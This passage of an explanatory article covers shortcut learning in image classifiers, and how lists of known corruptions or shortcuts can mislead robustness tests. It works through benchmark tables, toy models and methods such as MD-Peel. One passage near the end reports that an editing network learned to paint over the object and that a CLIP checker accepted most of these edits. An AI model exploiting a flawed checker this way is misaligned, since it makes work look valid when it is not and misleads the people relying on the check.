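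If the gains come from resemblance, they should shrink on a list of corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both lists. The table gives the error rates, in percent, for some published training methods.

| Training method | Errors on ImageNet-C | Errors on the new list | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new list |
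|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture, and Patch Gaussian adds noise in square patches. They score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new list of corruptions AugMix keeps about 60 per cent of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. The best method in the table was also uneven on the new list, cutting errors by 31 percentage points on one corruption and by about two on another.

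All these methods still beat ordinary training on the new list, so preparing for listed corruptions helped somewhat with unlisted ones. Five other networks, which relied mainly on different designs or training procedures instead of altered pictures, showed no consistent drop on the new list.

Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting corruptions the way machine-learning researchers split data, with some for training, some for tuning and some held back for the final test. The held-back corruptions must look different from the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich had supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, but these resembled the original 15 too closely for the split to work. Euro NCAP's random draw holds nothing back in this sense, because the list it draws from is public.

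Newer models cope with most of the original list. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, on 19 corruptions. Only two kinds of noise lowered accuracy consistently across versions of the model, and only at higher strengths. The benchmark leaves out the highest strength, which often hides the object altogether. These results don't show how CLIP would do on a new list like the one Mintun and colleagues built.

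### City cars in the countryside

A shortcut is a cue that a network can use to reach an answer, whereas noise and blur make the right answer harder to see. Removing one shortcut can therefore make a network rely more on another, which Li and colleagues named the "Whac-A-Mole" problem in 2023. In UrbanCars, one of their tests, a network must tell city cars from country cars by their body type. In training, 95 per cent of the cars have a matching background, and 95 per cent have a matching object beside them, such as a hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car. An ordinary network was right 97.6 per cent of the time when the background and object both matched the car, but 28.4 per cent when both were mismatched.

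In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) rebuilt this collection and compared several remedies. One is Just Train Twice, which trains a network, then retrains it with extra weight on the pictures it got wrong. Another edits the training pictures so that background and object no longer predict the type of car. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Usual pairings | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
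|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 37.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 92.2 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
| Background and object both edited | 97.3 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 97.8 |

The Just Train Twice method doubled accuracy when both the background and the object were wrong, but lowered it by nearly 13 percentage points when only the object was wrong. Researchers usually report the gap between a network's accuracy with the usual pairings and its accuracy with a wrong background. Just Train Twice shrank that gap from 8.3 points to 1.2, which makes the background problem look almost solved, but it did so mainly by making the network worse at pictures with the usual pairings. Accuracy with a wrong background hardly rose.

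Li and colleagues also made ImageNet-W, which adds watermarks to ImageNet photographs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied watermarks and backgrounds together in *MiMu*. They trained networks on pictures of objects alone, with a background, with a watermark, or with both, then tested the networks on pictures with random backgrounds and watermarks.

The network trained on objects alone did best, and the one trained with only backgrounds added did worst. The network trained with both backgrounds and watermarks did better than the one with only backgrounds, but worse than the one with only watermarks. A developer who started with both and removed only the watermarks could therefore end up with a worse network, because it would rely more on the background. Zhao and colleagues warn that this can happen when developers don't know which shortcut is stronger.

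### Three signals, two of them shortcuts

For example, suppose a program estimates a quantity *y*, such as the severity of an illness, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across patients. The program receives three signals, each equal to *y* plus independent noise. One is the true cue, with a noise variance of 1. The other two are shortcuts with a noise variance of 0.25, so they are more accurate than the true cue in training.

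The program multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. The weights that minimise the mean squared error are

weight = (1 ÷ the signal's noise variance) ÷ (1 + the sum of 1 ÷ noise variance over all signals).

For these signals, 1 ÷ noise variance is 1, 4 and 4, so the denominator is 10 and the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. If the developer randomises the first shortcut in training, that shortcut becomes useless, the denominator falls to 6, and the weights become 0.17, 0 and 0.67.

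A tester now scrambles a shortcut by replacing it with an unrelated signal of the same variance, 1.25. If the second shortcut is the one scrambled, the retrained program's error is

(5/6)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 1 + (2/3)² × 1.25 ≈ 1.28.

The first term is the part of *y* that the program misses, the second is noise from the true cue and the third comes from the scrambled signal. The other cases work the same way:

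| Randomised in training | Nothing scrambled | First scrambled | Second scrambled | Both scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| First shortcut | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Both shortcuts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A tester who has listed only the first shortcut sees the error fall from 0.50 to 0.17 and reports a large improvement. But the error when the second shortcut fails has risen from 0.50 to 1.28, which is worse than the error of 1 from always guessing the mean. The training shifted most of the weight to the second shortcut, the best signal left, without teaching the program anything new about the true cue.

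Randomising both shortcuts gives the same error in every test, but under ordinary conditions that error is five times the original. A developer who competes on accuracy under ordinary conditions therefore has a reason not to randomise a shortcut.

The damage depends on how strong the unlisted shortcut is. If the second shortcut had a noise variance of 4, scrambling it after the same retraining would raise the error only from 0.44 to 0.57.

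### What a complete list would guarantee

In theory, a complete list solves the problem. According to Alavi's summary, Veitch and colleagues showed in 2021 that a model depends only on the features that matter if its answers stay the same under a complete family of valid interventions. It then keeps working however the shortcuts change. The last row of the table above shows a simple case.

But training data alone can't show whether a list is complete. Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that, in general, nobody can identify shortcuts without extra information. Alavi gives a short proof, which the earlier example of stars and moons illustrates. In training, the shape and the location of each object always pointed to the same answer. A star in a place where only moons had appeared should be labeled "star" if the task is to judge by shape, but "moon" if the task is to judge by location.

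The training data fit both tasks equally well, but any answer to the new picture is right for one task and wrong for the other. So a network's accuracies on such pictures under the two tasks add up to 100 per cent, and at least one of them is 50 per cent or less. Information about which task is intended has to come from outside the training data, such as from a person who says that location shouldn't matter, or from pictures where shape and location don't go together.

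Some training methods are meant to work without this information by penalising large weights, so that a model doesn't depend too much on any one feature. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed five such penalties. A shortcut can look the same as a true cause that nobody has listed. If the two always occur together in training, one common penalty may keep the shortcut and drop the cause. Another shrinks the weights of both, so the model loses useful information along with the shortcut.

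### What a partial list guarantees

Alavi worked out what happens when developers cover only some of the shortcuts, meaning that they randomise those in training. The theory describes a simple model that gives yes-or-no answers. Each cue has a strength,

strength = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is how often the cue agrees with the right answer in training. The model adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts those of the cues that point to the wrong one. If the total is above zero, it answers correctly. Covering a shortcut removes it from the sum.

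In one of Alavi's examples, the true cue agrees with the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and three shortcuts, here called A, B and C, do so 95, 88 and 60 per cent of the time. The true cue has a strength of 1.4, and the shortcuts have strengths of 2.9, 2.0 and 0.4. The table gives the total when the true cue is right but some shortcuts mislead.

| Misleading shortcuts | None covered | A covered | A and B covered |
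|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.7 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| B and C | 1.9 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | −4.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

In the Whac-A-Mole effect, a model relies on two shortcuts, A and B. Hiding A helps when A is misleading. But when only B is misleading, hiding A causes errors, because A had been pointing to the right answer and outweighing B.

The bottom row is always the worst case, and it never gets worse as coverage grows. The list doesn't have to be complete, because once A and B are eliminated, the true cue outweighs C by itself. But a tester can't use this to decide when to stop adding to the list, because that would require knowing the strength of shortcuts nobody has thought of.

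The guarantee applies to the number of right answers when shortcuts point the wrong way, but not to every measure of error. In the three-signal example, randomising the first shortcut raised the squared error, measured with both shortcuts scrambled, from 1.22 to 1.28.

Alavi also tested the theory on real networks. One experiment used small pictures of cats and dogs with eight added marks, including a coloured corner patch, a tint, a border and a stripe. Each mark matched the animal 95 per cent of the time. Some networks were trained with the first four marks randomised, as if a committee had listed those and missed the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

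| Marks randomised in training | Ordinary test | Some of the first four mislead | Some of the other four mislead | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 98.0 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| First four | 99.2 | 100.0 | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| All eight | 72.6 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 68.6 |

After training on the partial list, the networks scored 100 per cent on the listed variations and 99.2 per cent on the ordinary test. Their accuracy on the unlisted marks had fallen by 42 percentage points, which neither score indicated.

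The marks in this experiment were unusually strong compared with the animals, which the networks recognised only about 73 per cent of the time when the marks were absent. Alavi found smaller effects with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, where the shortcuts were the background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, and covering the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent. When both were misleading, accuracy rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 with the background covered, 85.8 with the watermark covered, and 98.2 with both covered. A partial list was clearly worth having here, since covering one shortcut lowered accuracy by about four to six points when only the other was misleading, but raised it by 19 to 27 points when both were.

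### Edits that change the right answer

These results assume that each edit leaves the right answer unchanged. Developers increasingly use AI to make and check the edits, and both steps can go wrong. For example, a program replacing the background might also paint over the bird, and the network would then be trained on a picture with the wrong label.

For the simple model, Alavi calculated how many faulty edits training can tolerate. If one shortcut remains uncovered, the limit is

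(*p* − *q*) ÷ (2*p* − 1),

where *p* is how often the true cue agrees with the right answer in training and *q* is how often the remaining shortcut does. With *p* at 80 per cent and *q* at 60 per cent, up to a third of the edits can be faulty before the worst case fails. If *q* is 75 per cent, the limit falls to about 8 per cent. A developer who doesn't know about the remaining shortcut can't calculate the limit.

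When Alavi covered only the background in the bird photographs and deliberately put the wrong kind of bird into 5 per cent of the edits, worst-case accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. With both shortcuts covered, it was still 85.9 per cent when 10 per cent of the edits were faulty. Training too closely on faulty edits lowers accuracy further. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, a single faulty edit among 1,000 reduced worst-case accuracy to zero once the model had learned to fit it.

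Rewording prompts carries the same risk, since some of Zhou and colleagues' indirect questions lost the intent of the original request. A developer who trained a chatbot to treat every original request and its indirect version alike would teach it some wrong answers.

### What lists and natural samples can still catch

Testing for known failures is still worthwhile, because a laboratory that adds reflective strips to its list of outfits will catch the next car that doesn't slow for someone wearing them.

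A tester can even put a limit on the error that listed variations cause. Alavi proves a bound which, leaving aside sampling error, is

error under listed edits ≤ ordinary error + *c* ÷ (1 − *f*),

where *c* is the share of accepted edits that change the model's answer and *f* is the share of accepted edits that are faulty, which people or another model estimate by checking a sample. If the ordinary error is 1 per cent, *c* is 3 per cent and *f* is 6 per cent, the error is at most about 4.2 per cent. The bound requires that the checker accept or reject edits without favouring those that leave the model's answer unchanged. It covers one edit at a time, not combinations, and applies only to the kinds of edit on the list. In the bird photographs it was also loose, at 8 to 9 per cent compared with a measured error of under 2 per cent.

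A broad factor on the list can catch a shortcut that nobody would have named. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was reading subtle facial expressions, and he couldn't answer when the questioner's face was hidden. An investigator could discover this by hiding the questioner, without first guessing which expressions mattered.

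Natural samples can also include conditions that nobody listed. In the experiment with eight marks, each mark is misleading one time in 20, so two or more of the four unlisted marks would mislead in about 1.4 per cent of ordinary pictures, or about 140 in a test of 10,000. The networks trained on the partial list would make about 80 errors in all on that test, and someone who looked through those errors might well notice the marks. The networks got every picture wrong when all four unlisted marks were misleading, but that happens in only one picture in 160,000, so most samples of 10,000 would contain none.

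A sample helps more if it comes from a place where the shortcuts no longer predict the answer, as the Indiana X-rays did for one of the pneumonia networks. Researchers agree less on whether artificial variations can stand in for natural ones. Mintun and colleagues cite two 2020 studies that reached conflicting conclusions about whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real ones. They suggest that whether gains carry over depends on how closely the artificial corruptions resemble the real ones, which would explain the disagreement, but they didn't test this.

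### Searching without a list

Some methods look for shortcuts in a model's mistakes or in its internal features. ShortcutProbe, which Zheng, Ye and Zhang published in 2025, does both. Without being given a list of shortcuts, it uses held-out pictures to find combinations of internal features that act as shortcuts, then retrains the network's last layer to rely on them less.

In Alavi's comparison, ShortcutProbe raised worst-case accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0 to 88.5 per cent. It also worked well on a standard set of bird pictures and on the celebrity photographs in CelebA, but it brought no improvement on two sets of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds. A likely reason is that the method learns from a model's mistakes, and the networks made fewer than ten errors per breed on the held-out dog pictures, compared with dozens or hundreds per category in the other collections. That could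 be a problem for safety testing, where the failures that matter are often rare.

Alavi's own method, MD-Peel, also uses answers that were right but uncertain. It works in four steps:

1. It collects pictures that the network got wrong or was unsure about, and others that it got right with great confidence.
2. AI models describe both groups and suggest how they differ, for example that one group more often shows the sea.
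3. The method adds or removes each suspected feature and measures how much the network's confidence changes.
4. It checks a sample of the edits and retrains the network with the ones that pass.

In the bird photographs with two shortcuts, MD-Peel identified both the background and the watermark, though in one run it detected the watermark only after it had dealt with the background. It also found both shortcuts in UrbanCars and raised worst-case accuracy there to 94.1 per cent. However, the method only had to select the right edits from a ready-made set of exact ones, which included swapping the background, the object or the watermark, so it still relied partly on a list.

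When AI also had to create the edits, worst-case accuracy was 72.0 per cent on UrbanCars and 78.9 per cent on the bird photographs, compared with 98.0 per cent on the bird photographs with the exact edits. The image editors that Alavi tried succeeded in adding or removing a watermark in at most 9 per cent of attempts. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was the person's gender. MD-Peel flagged gender as a possible shortcut, but its edits often seemed to change the hair or the person too, so the check rejected them. The retrained networks did slightly worse than ordinary ones.

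MD-Peel also missed two well-known shortcuts in text. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and models often rely on how many words the sentences share or whether the second contains "not". In five runs, MD-Peel confirmed neither shortcut and mostly reported differences of style. It never proposed shared words as a shortcut, because it examined features of the text and not how the two sentences were related. Training on a fixed list of 12 kinds of rewriting did at least as well. It scored 64.7 per cent on a test designed to expose these shortcuts, compared with 62.8 for MD-Peel and 59.0 for ordinary training.

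Alavi also had a neural network generate its own edits, using CLIP to check that each edited picture still showed the right object. The editing network learned to paint over the object, and CLIP accepted 79 per cent of these edits in the cat and dog pictures and 92 per cent in the bird photographs. With a perfect checker, the editing network found almost nothing. In UrbanCars it never learned to swap the background, although doing so changes 23 per cent of an ordinary network's answers.

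How a tester scores each variation also affects what the test finds. In the experiment with eight marks, altering one mark at a time changed at most 1.3 per cent of the answers, because the other seven still pointed to the same answer. A version of Alavi's method that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, even with all eight marks on its list. A version that measured the change in the network's confidence found all eight in every run. A car could pass Euro NCAP's single-layer tests and still have a similar weakness. A laboratory could look for this weakness by recording whether the car hit the dummy and, if it didn't, how far short of the dummy it stopped.
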